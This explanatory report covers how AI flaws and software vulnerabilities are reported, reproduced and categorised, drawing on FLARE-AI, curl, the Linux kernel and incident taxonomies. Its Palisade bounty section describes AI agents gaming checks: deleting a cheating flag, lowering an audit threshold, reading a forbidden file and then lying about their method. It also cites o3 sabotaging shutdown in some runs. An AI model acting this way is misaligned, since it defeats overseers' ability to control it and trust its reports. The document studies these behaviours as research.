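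Reproduction steps, a conversation identifier and prior publication are all optional, so a report can meet the minimum and still lack what developers asked for. The paper's sample report, for example, gives the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes, and the version as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a name that covered several releases. The fact that the attack uses the API appears only in the report's free text.

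Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that FLARE-AI produces better reports or speeds up triage. They leave its effects on reporting rates, triage efficiency and coordination to future research. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Participants ran into confusing terms and missing options, but the sessions included no comparison with reports from existing forms. They also provide little evidence of how a frightened or inexperienced user would cope.

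*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI, at its launch on 1 July 2026, as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one route leads to CERT's platform, where experts review each report and contact affected companies if necessary. With a working route, researchers could randomly assign people to FLARE-AI or an older form and count how many of their reports the staff receiving them could reproduce.

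### Why AI failures are hard to reproduce

A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary because the language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random, with more likely pieces picked more often. One different word early in an answer can change the rest of it.

The model also receives more than the question. The company adds hidden instructions, and the product may add search results, files or notes from earlier conversations. If the chatbot had a saved note that the father once complained about bleeding gums, that note might have influenced its advice. His daughter couldn't recreate the failure using her own account, and neither she nor an engineer would necessarily know why.

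Silent model updates add to the difficulty. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that an issue may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. So if an engineer sees nothing wrong, the reported failure may be rare, depend on missing context, no longer exist or never have happened.

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of missing it in 50 independent attempts is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

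| How often the behaviour occurs | Missed in 10 runs | Missed in 50 runs | Missed in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 7% | 48% | 3% | Almost never |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 86% |

It takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% behaviour at least once. Fifty runs without the behaviour are reasonable evidence that its rate is below about 6%, but they can't rule out a rate of 2%. If people asked the chatbot about blood thinners 100,000 times a month, a 2% failure rate would produce 2,000 bad answers.

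The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failing as the original conversation. If the failure depended on the father's saved notes, an engineer could run the question 10,000 times without them and learn very little.

### Palisade's bounty for misbehaving agents

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, avoided many of these problems by having people submit the agent's whole working environment. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Each entry had to include a prompt, a description and a Docker container, a package of the files and software the agent would use.

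In the bounty notice, *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, the organisers offered up to $1,000 per submission and promised to reproduce the behaviour before paying. Palisade ran the entries with an agent based on OpenAI's o3. A language model searched the logs for misalignment, and then people reviewed all the examples.

Of 295 submissions, nine (3%) won prizes, worth $3,750 in total. Turtayev and colleagues do not break down why the other 286 failed, so the paper doesn't show how many were impossible to reproduce. The eight judging criteria suggest possible reasons. A case had to be new, plausible and harmful, fit what AI can do now or soon, and arise without a contrived prompt. It also had to present a threat that non-experts could grasp, be explainable in two or three sentences and have "viral potential".

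An accurate report of a dull failure could therefore lose the contest. Because the contest was for compelling examples, its 3% success rate can't be used to estimate how many public complaints are true.

In the winning entry, the agent had to solve a puzzle by hand, moving eight disks between stacks, but it wrote a program to generate the moves. When the game detected this and created a file marking the attempt as cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another entry, an agent auditing financial transactions lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 after a checking tool reported that the agent had found too few. It never restored the original threshold.

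Some of the winning prompts strongly encouraged deception. In two number-guessing tasks, the prompt said that judges would read only one short file and generally wouldn't review the logs. One agent read the secret number in a file that was off limits, made a wrong guess first to look less suspicious, and then claimed to have searched systematically. The deception was real, but the example doesn't show how often agents deceive people when they lack such an easy opportunity. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could refine their entries until they met the criteria, and that this differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use.

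### What a transcript, settings and repeated runs can establish

A transcript that matches the company's log proves the behaviour happened at least once. It also shows what came before. In the blood thinner case, it might show that the father had asked about a different medicine, or that the chatbot had told him to check with his dentist. A screenshot is weaker evidence because someone can crop or edit it.

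The log of an agent's commands is more reliable than the agent's own account. In one of Palisade's winning cases, the agent wrote a file in a forbidden folder to pass an audit, and later deleted it. Its first summary mentioned the file. When asked during Palisade's assessment how it had done the job, the agent left out this step and said it had taken care to avoid the folder. Someone who read only the later answers would have thought it had followed the rules.

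The settings include the model, version, date, hidden instructions, tools and saved memory. An engineer can use them to recreate the conditions and look for other complaints about the same version. The user of a commercial chatbot usually knows the date and perhaps the model's name.

Repeated runs show how often the behaviour occurs under those conditions. Turtayev and colleagues cite an experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, but it is still much more informative than a single transcript. An engineer who ran the test only ten times would have had a roughly even chance of seeing no sabotage.

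Running the same prompt again can't show whether the failure depends on its wording, so a tester also has to vary the prompt. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing variations of a single example to find out whether it is serious misalignment or merely a jailbreak. If the misbehaviour disappears when the tester removes one suggestive sentence, that sentence is probably part of the cause. Palisade did not try variations of the winning prompts, but it published the submissions so that others could.

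### How much to ask of the public

Strict standards for reports save work. A company that receives 2,000 reports a week and spends an hour on each needs 50 full-time staff. A reproducer, meaning a script or set of steps that triggers the misbehaviour again, may cut that hour to a few minutes, and the company can rerun it to check the fix. If the company pays for reports, it also has to make sure that the misbehaviour wasn't a fluke or made up.

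The argument against these standards is that ordinary users may be the first to see a failure and can rarely meet them. They don't have the version number or the hidden instructions, and they had no reason to record a conversation before it went wrong. The forum post on bounties also argues that OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents is far too high, since a flaw that appears in only one scenario can still cause substantial damage. An attack that works 20% of the time would fall below the threshold, but an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people would hijack about 200 agents.

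The rule may be looser in practice. According to the post, the programme's detailed terms accept partial or probabilistic attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show the result was not a one-off. The post also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The post's author thinks this is more likely to be because OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust than because the company was rejecting good reports.

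Participants in a public contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference looked for ways in which a model violated its model card, a document describing its intended behaviour. The judges at AI Village, the group behind the contest, lowered the standard for reports by adding a $50 prize for a single valid prompt, and they reviewed all the earlier reports again. They paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, a familiar kind of report. They then raised the standard for jailbreaks alone by excluding them from the new prize, though a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it showed that the model card needed to change.

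A company can avoid much of the dispute by setting a lower standard for investigating a complaint than for paying the reporter. Drug regulators ask the public for very little and leave the follow-up to professionals. AI companies can often follow up more easily than regulators can, because they store the conversations. If a report button attached the conversation's identifier, staff could find the transcript, model version and settings without needing the user to provide them. Longpre and Appel's proposal includes automatically filled fields, and developers in the FLARE-AI consultation asked for automatic links to the session.

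The company could then run the father's question 150 times under the original conditions at little expense, which his daughter could not do. It would need his permission to read the conversation, and would have to act before its systems erased the deleted chat. If the chat was already gone, staff could still keep the complaint as an unconfirmed report and find it when someone else described the same advice.

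## What happens when reports become cheap to write

A minimum standard for reports saves work partly because meeting it takes effort. Few people would spend a weekend documenting a fault that didn't exist. A language model can now write a plausible report, with technical detail and steps to reproduce the fault, in minutes and for almost nothing, but a person still has to check whether it is true.

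In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), curl's creator and lead developer, cites an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. The figures come from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, but even at five minutes per review, checking the findings would cost nearly 70 times as much as producing them.

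### curl before and after it stopped paying

curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars and televisions among other things, and in 2025 a team of seven handled its security reports. The project began paying for vulnerabilities in 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

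By July 2025 curl had paid over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities, but Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, was wondering whether to stop paying for reports. About 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from about one in six in the past. Three or four team members each spent between half an hour and three hours on a report, so a single bad one could take up 12 hours of work. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

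One report from May 2025 described an attack using HTTP/3, a protocol for transferring web data. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Brockmeier writes that Stenberg wasted far too much time on the report.

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). At the end of that month, curl stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. The team soon missed features such as labels and a way to publish invalid reports, and Stenberg announced on his blog that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March,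 still without payment.

The reports that came in after the return were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described genuine vulnerabilities, a share equal to that of 2024 or slightly higher.

The table also draws on *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), and the 24 October and 21 November 2026 issues of Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*.

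| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | A small fraction |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | 12 awaiting publication, a record at the time |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 awaiting publication |
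| One week in November 2026 | 8 | None |

When curl received two reports a week and 5% of them were valid, it learned of a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks. At seven reports a week, with 15% valid, it learned of about one a week. The number of reports had grown three or four times and the number of valid ones about tenfold. Better reports also take longer to handle, because the team can't dismiss them at a glance and each confirmed flaw needs a fix and a public advisory.

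By May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports. The curl project then refused vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. The pause was hard to avoid for a small team, but it was risky. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's OSS Scanner, reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but curl rated the flaw HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels. It had not given a flaw that rating since October 2023. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, but the same report would have waited a month if it had come at the start of July.

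After the surge in October, curl changed its rules again. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October people should report LOW or MEDIUM severity vulnerabilities in the public GitHub tracker. Only HIGH and CRITICAL reports remain private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below HIGH, so nearly all new reports are now public.

### The same bugs on the same day

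The Linux kernel's private mailing list for security reports had a related problem. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, described it in a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted. The list received two or three reports a week around 2024, then about ten a week over the following year, with AI slop accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team brought in more maintainers to handle them.

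Duplicates also began to appear every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Different people were finding the same bugs by running the same or similar AI tools on the same code, and nobody outside the private list could see what others had sent. According to Tom's Hardware, maintainers spent their time sorting the duplicates and pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

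The kernel developers adopted a new policy that month. In his text for it, Tarreau (2026) tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". If several researchers can find the same bug on the same day, an attacker with the same tool probably can too, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. The reporter should still keep the reproducer off the public list and send it only if a maintainer asks.

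According to the policy, most of the reports to the security team concerned ordinary bugs that the reporter had wrongly classed as security bugs. This is compatible with Tarreau's remark that most reports were correct, because a tool's report can describe a bug accurately but be wrong about whether it helps an attacker. The policy therefore came with a list of bugs that don't count as security bugs, such as those that need physical access to the machine or that only an administrator can trigger.

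### Which countermeasures worked

curl tried the cheapest measures first. Its form asked people to declare whether they had used AI. Brockmeier reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and HackerOne's reputation scores failed for the same reason. Public shaming had some effect but did not end the bad reports.

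A declaration of AI use would help little now, even if everyone told the truth. In October, Stenberg wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports over the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. A filter that rejected reports involving AI would have rejected all the genuine vulnerabilities as well.

Ending payment is the hardest measure to judge, because other things changed at the same time. On 4 February Stenberg said early data suggested that it might not make much difference. By the end of the month the number of reports had fallen sharply, but people may not have found the new address on GitHub. After the return to HackerOne, the number rose above its old level with no money on offer, so ending payment did not reduce the volume for long. Projects that have never paid for reports can also be flooded. At Stenberg's February talk, an audience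 member described a 600% increase in reports to one such project.

Reports probably improved mostly because AI tools got better. The kernel list went from slop to mostly correct reports at the start of 2026, months before its new policy. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, confirmed the trend towards more and better reports. Removing the reward may also have driven away some of curl's worst reporters, but it's impossible to tell how many from the curl figures alone. Stenberg had also feared losing skilled researchers who worked for the money, and the record number of confirmed vulnerabilities would hide any such loss.

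Asking for a reproducer is more useful, though it no longer deters people from writing reports. Stenberg notes that producing one used to be complicated work for the reporter and is now "just a prompt or two". But a maintainer who runs a reproducer quickly finds out whether the bug exists. The false HTTP/3 report contained debugger output, which is easy to invent, and someone had to read and judge it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* therefore tells people to test the reproducer before sending it, and warns that maintainers may ignore reports that don't follow this and its other advice for AI users.

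Even a working reproducer can't show how serious a bug is. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, with reproducers, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of LOW severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

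Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. That share is not directly comparable with the spring figure of 15% to 16%, because curl had meanwhile raised its bar for a LOW severity rating. Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of other reports to curl in 2026. The one completely wrong finding was the most dangerous to accept, because its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

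Both projects also ask for a patch, a proposed change to the code. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. That is still better than in February, when Stenberg told the audience that AI patches were never good. AI reports still often run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, so Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words. Someone who can't write one probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to report it.

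Rejecting reports also takes work. In one case, a reporter wanted a CVE number for a curl bug that appeared only if a web address began with a dot. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered it too improbable to count as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees CVE disputes of this kind, and the team explained its decision three times between February and June 2026 before MITRE agreed with it.

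### What an open queue changes

In curl's public tracker, each possible vulnerability starts with a label marking it as awaiting assessment. Anyone may comment. The team then assigns a severity, or none, and will reconsider if someone makes a convincing objection. In the week to 21 November, none of the eight new reports turned out to be a vulnerability. Stenberg found it convenient that the reports were already in the ordinary tracker, because the team could downgrade one to a normal bug just by changing its label.

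Outsiders have begun to help. More than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026 by then, a record, and Stenberg writes that newcomers can now find more ways to contribute. They often propose fixes for bugs from the public queue. Many also use AI, and someone has to review what they send. Even before the queue opened, curl had limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

Six weeks of results are too few to show whether openness reduces the number of reports. The quiet week in November may have been chance. In the newsletter of 5 December 2026, Stenberg described the volume as still quite large, and harder to count now that most reports go straight to GitHub. Another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner arrived that week, and the team postponed them until after its next release.

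People may not look for duplicates before they write a report, even when the queue is public. The tracker for Claude Code is public and still receives many duplicates. A public queue helps most when reporters, or their AI tools, search it. It may help Linux more, because even a careful researcher had no way to check the private Linux list.

Openness also gives attackers more time. The curl project accepts this for minor flaws, since a bug that hardly anyone could exploit does limited damage if it becomes known a few weeks early. Stenberg thinks people are unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem.

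### How far this applies to complaints about AI

Someone who complains that a chatbot frightened them or deleted their files usually wants help, and isn't paid for reporting. Ending payments could therefore affect only AI companies' bounty programmes, which attract people looking for money. Those programmes have some protection against slop because they require evidence that an attack works repeatedly, but OpenAI's staff still have to run each attack to check that it does.

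Demanding a reproducer would be a worse filter for complaints than for code, because the people best able to supply one would be those with an AI tool that searches for faults automatically. Stenberg observes that AI-found bugs tend to be ones that no user ever ran into, whereas users complain because something went wrong for them. If an AI company prioritised the most complete reports, it could put theoretical failures ahead of the complaint from the woman whose father stopped taking his blood thinner. Recording whether a failure occurred in ordinary use or in a deliberate search would help staff tell these two kinds of failure apart.

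A transcript is as easy to invent as debugger output. Requiring one, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did for posts on X, excludes careless inventions, but anyone can have a language model write a convincing transcript. As fakes become easier to make, incident databases and regulators depend more on companies to check their own logs.

An open queue raises two problems that curl doesn't have. A chatbot conversation may contain medical details, and publishing it could hurt the person who complained. For some AI failures, publishing the description also gives readers the attack itself, since a jailbreak can be a single paragraph that anyone could copy. Exploiting a software flaw often takes far more work, as it did with the HIGH flaw in curl.

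One compromise, based on the kernel's rule, is to publish that a problem exists but keep the reproducer private. An AI company could list the product, the date, the general behaviour and whether anyone is working on it, while withholding transcripts and prompts. Users could then see that the company knows of a fault, and outside researchers could see when a complaint had gone unanswered for months. For the most dangerous failures, such as a way to obtain weapons advice, even a general description may show attackers where to look, so these reports belong in a private channel, like curl's HIGH and CRITICAL reports.

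AI companies could also copy the kernel's list of things that are not security bugs. The kernel documentation tells reporters to have their AI tool read that list before it assesses a bug. A similar page for a chatbot could explain that memory features use earlier conversations and that location estimates come from the internet connection. A user's assistant could check the page and explain the behaviour, or add the relevant details to a complaint. The page should not discourage reports. If it did, the Gemini user whose assistant hid its use of stored information might never have reported the concealment.

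### Campaigns and viral posts

People already use AI to write complaints about AI. The user in Washington who complained to the Federal Trade Commission seems to have used ChatGPT for help, and azkore used Claude to write the analysis of the Claude Code tracker. Both texts came from individual users with a grievance, so neither is evidence of a coordinated campaign.

A campaign of false reports would take little effort, though, and would do the most damage where analysts rely on counts. Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 complaints about a chatbot, five of which allege that it encouraged self-harm. If a campaigner sends 30 invented, differently worded complaints of this kind, the share rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. An analyst looking for unusual patterns, as drug-safety analysts do, would see a nearly sevenfold increase. Methods that detect duplicates by their wording would probably miss the invented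 complaints. The regulator could ask each complainant for the date and conversation identifier, then ask the company to confirm that the conversations exist.

Honest reporters can also distort a count this way if they use the same tool, as happened with the kernel's duplicate reports. A question on the reporting form about how the person found the problem would help an analyst allow for this.

A viral post produces many reports without any coordination. Thousands of users may share one item, often out of outrage, and each share can lead to a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual exploitation. The center lets online platforms bundle these reports, so that investigators receive one instead of thousands. Bundling can reduce the number of reports while the number of incidents stays the same, so anyone comparing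 years needs to know when it began.

An AI company could bundle complaints about a widely shared screenshot, provided it separated people who had only seen the post from people who had seen the failure themselves. Suppose 2,000 complaints arrive in two days about a chatbot's dangerous answer. In 1,900, people forward the same screenshot. The other 100 come from people who tried the question themselves and attached their own conversations. The 1,900 belong in one bundle, with the count kept as a measure of public concern. The 100 are reports of separate events, and they may show which product versions give the answer and what wording triggers it. They can't show how often it happens, because people who received a harmless answer had little reason to write in.

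## How reports are put into categories, and what categories hide

After a company has grouped the copies of a viral complaint, categories help it decide who should read the other complaints. Staff can send a complaint labelled "self-harm" to people with clinical training and one labelled "leaked data" to the security team. Analysts also need categories to count problems and compare products. For example, a regulator can find that liver failure makes up 3% of a drug's cases only if the people recording those cases all gave it the same name.

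A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for applying them. Drug regulators share one, but the reporting forms of AI companies and incident databases use incompatible lists of categories.

### How MedDRA turns "queasy" into a number

The standard vocabulary for adverse reactions is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which first appeared in 1999. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, describe how it works from the inside, since they belong to the organisation that maintains it. It has five levels, with 27 broad classes at the top. The example in this table comes from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*

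| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term | Nausea |
| Lowest level term | Queasy |

A coder using MedDRA reads the reporter's words and picks the closest of more than 78,000 lowest-level terms. The dictionary then supplies the higher levels automatically. One patient may write "queasy" and another "sick to my stomach", but an analyst who searches for nausea will find both. Some terms belong to two classes, such as influenza, which is both an infection and a respiratory disorder. MedDRA also has ready-made searches that gather the terms for one condition from different parts of the dictionary.

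New versions of MedDRA come out every March and September. Users can ask for new terms, and medical officers review each request. For the March 2026 version, they processed 1,380 requests and approved 1,042, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) tells companies and authorities to coordinate the date they switch, so that their systems can still communicate.

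The COVID-19 pandemic tested this timetable. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for the disease, so coders had to use more general terms for seven weeks, until an extra release on 19 April added 68 specific ones. The regular September release added 61 more. Seven weeks is fast for an international dictionary, but the whole world was already watching COVID-19, and a rare reaction to a single drug would not get the same priority.

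People code the same report differently even with a good dictionary. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*, gave 11 deliberately ambiguous reports to 26 Norwegian coders. Only 36% of the answers matched the standard set of terms exactly. In 30% the coder had replaced a standard term with another, and in 18% the coder had left a term out. In one report, the patient felt "down and moody", tired despite enough sleep, worn out and low on energy. The standard answer has five separate terms for this, so coders could differ from it in many ways.

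The test was strict, because one missing term made an answer count as different. Garmann and colleagues cite an earlier study of HIV trials in which two trained coders made errors in 12% of cases. But Garmann and colleagues had to drop a twelfth report from their survey because they couldn't agree on the right answer. The coders' sense of which reports were difficult didn't predict where they would make errors, so a supervisor can't rely on them to pass on the hard cases.

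### Weaknesses, causes and harms

Software security has lists of weaknesses, which describe what is wrong with a program rather than who got hurt. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, has one for products built on language models. It ranks ten risks, chosen from 20 candidates. They include prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks the model, and excessive agency, in which a system has more power to act than its job requires. These labels help engineers choose a fix, but the list leaves out many AI harms. For example, it doesn't cover a facial recognition system that misidentifies someone, because that system isn't a language model.

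Researchers who study AI incidents have built several taxonomies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | The harm, and whether it is tangible | Financial loss |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause | Distributional bias |
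| MIT causal | Who or what caused the event, whether on purpose, and when | An AI, by accident, after release |
| MIT domain | The subject area, with seven domains and 24 subdomains | Privacy and security |

The AI Incident Database hosts all four taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety may be useful, since a lawyer and an engineer want different things from the same record. But none of the taxonomies covers the whole database, so a researcher who wants to know how often a given technical cause leads to financial loss can use only the incidents that somebody has coded for both.

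### The incidents that resisted classification

Paeth and colleagues looked for incidents that were difficult to handle with the AI Incident Database's methods. The database then held more than 750 incidents, and coders had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them and GMF to 188. The difficult incidents included the long-running scandals, disinformation campaigns and repeated car crashes that also make events hard to count. When an incident lasts for years, the company may change the model several times, and each version may fail for a different reason, so a coder looking for the technical cause may find several.

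Harm to society at large was also hard to classify. In one incident, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, so a coder would record either no harm or a serious case, depending on whether they require an injured person or count damage to public debate.

Some incidents did not fit the GMF taxonomy, which is used to record what went wrong technically. A deepfake, for example, can do great harm when the software works exactly as its makers intended. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying GMF to such incidents. That is better than inventing a fault, but it means that a table of technical causes will omit much of the deliberate misuse.

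More careful coders would not solve all of this, because some of the facts are missing. The database's public sources seldom describe a system's design. Companies know more, but they may have kept too few logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. Cause is even harder to establish, because the coder has to judge what would have happened without the AI. A man who stops his medication after a chatbot tells him to might have stopped anyway, and nobody could tell from a log. Severity is also hard to judge when the harm is intangible, because a coder often can't tell whether a loss of dignity or privacy occurred or was only possible.

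Paeth and colleagues describe several ways to handle this uncertainty. GMF coders mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the passage that supports it and their reasons. A later editor can then change a "potential" label to "known" or remove it. The CSET team repeatedly revised its definitions and examples, and added questions that direct coders to the essential details. This reduced the differences between coders but didn't eliminate them, partly because people's culture and experience affect how they judge harm.

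The "known" and "potential" marks are probably the most useful of these for triage, since they take seconds to add. An analyst can count only the known causes, then include the potential ones and see whether the ranking changes.

### Measuring whether coders agree

If two people code the same reports, some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders sort 100 reports into "serious" and "not serious", and they agree on 80. If each calls half the reports serious, chance alone predicts agreement on 50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

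(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose instead that the two coders each mark only 10 of the 100 reports as serious, with no overlap. They disagree on 20 reports and agree on 80, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is about −0.1. A company that reported "80% agreement" in both cases would hide that, in the second, its coders had no shared idea of what makes a report serious.

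The largest recent test of coder agreement on AI incidents is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, for the type of harm and the failure mode. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta coded 20 incidents that the author had already coded. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 faults in live AI services by root cause and coded 31 of them a second time.

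| Study | What the coders decided | Incidents checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure | 20 | 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause, from four | 31 | 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | 150 | 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 150 | 0.58 |

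The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because two coders who agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run would still have a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The engineer also found some of the cases ambiguous. When a chatbot invents legal citations, the taxonomy allows the incident to be classed as hallucination, which is the mechanism, or as legal liability, which is the consequence. Both coders happened to go by the consequence.

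The score of 0.89 is more believable because there were only four broad causes, and engineers sorting their own services' faults probably had better information than someone reading a newspaper. However, its margin of error extends down to 0.75.

Jiao and colleagues' figures are the best guide to how consistently coders categorise public reports. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so they call their findings on failure modes provisional. Their coders had the most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and a breach of social norms from a breach of rules. They agreed least about what might have happened in the worst case. This is a problem for triage, because a company often has to decide how urgent a complaint is before it knows how much harm was done.

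### Language models as coders

A language model can categorise thousands of reports in the time a person needs for a few dozen. In a small test, one model's answers agreed with people's about as well as people's answers agreed with each other. Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge whether incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles, and four people do the same for a question about chatbots and self-harm. They compared these answers with those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model.

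| Question | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did worse on one part of the vehicle question, whether the injury had happened. Its average kappa with people there was 0.51, against 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues distrust one perfect score between the model and a person on the chatbot question, since that person may have seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that score, the other three average about 0.75. They call the exercise a sanity check, and it covers a single run of one model.

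*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify who had done what to repair the damage after 1,060 incidents. On a sample of 200, the model matched human labels 87% of the time for the action and 79% for who was responsible. These accuracy figures are not corrected for chance. The sample contained 20 incidents for each kind of action, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise for an action that is rare in the full collection.

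An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into OWASP's 20 candidate risks, and people then checked some of the labels. The checked labels were correct 93% of the time for prompt injection, but only 13% of the time for weaknesses in the databases that models use to look up text by meaning, because the models confused these with related problems such as poisoned training data.

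Some researchers run the model several times on each report. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) classified each incident three times and kept the labels that came up at least twice. This reduces random errors, but a model that misunderstands a category will probably make the same mistake on every run.

Kappa also doesn't reveal new kinds of failure. If a complaint describes a failure that nobody has seen before, and both the model and the human coder file it under "hallucination", their labels count as agreement and kappa goes up.

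### Do fixed categories hide new failures?

The argument that categories hide new kinds of failure is that a coder with a list and a deadline picks the nearest label. The new failure then looks like one more case of an old one, and anyone who reads only the totals will miss it.

The classifier behind Lambros and Wilson's incident ranking never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the 1,200 incidents in their human-checked set belonged there. It put each of those incidents under one of the 20 language model risks instead. A larger model recognised about half of them as out of scope. Most were probably not new, since the category was full of familiar harms like biased hiring tools. But a classifier that never uses the label would also put an unknown kind of failure under one of the existing risks.

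*When AI Fails, What's Next?* applied an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk to what organisations reportedly did after incidents. The original taxonomy had no suitable place for responses such as lawsuits or flat denial, so the study added four categories to it. These received between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the database. Without them, a coder would have had to leave those responses out or put them in categories that didn't fit.

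People who defend fixed categories have several replies, and most of them are good as far as they go.

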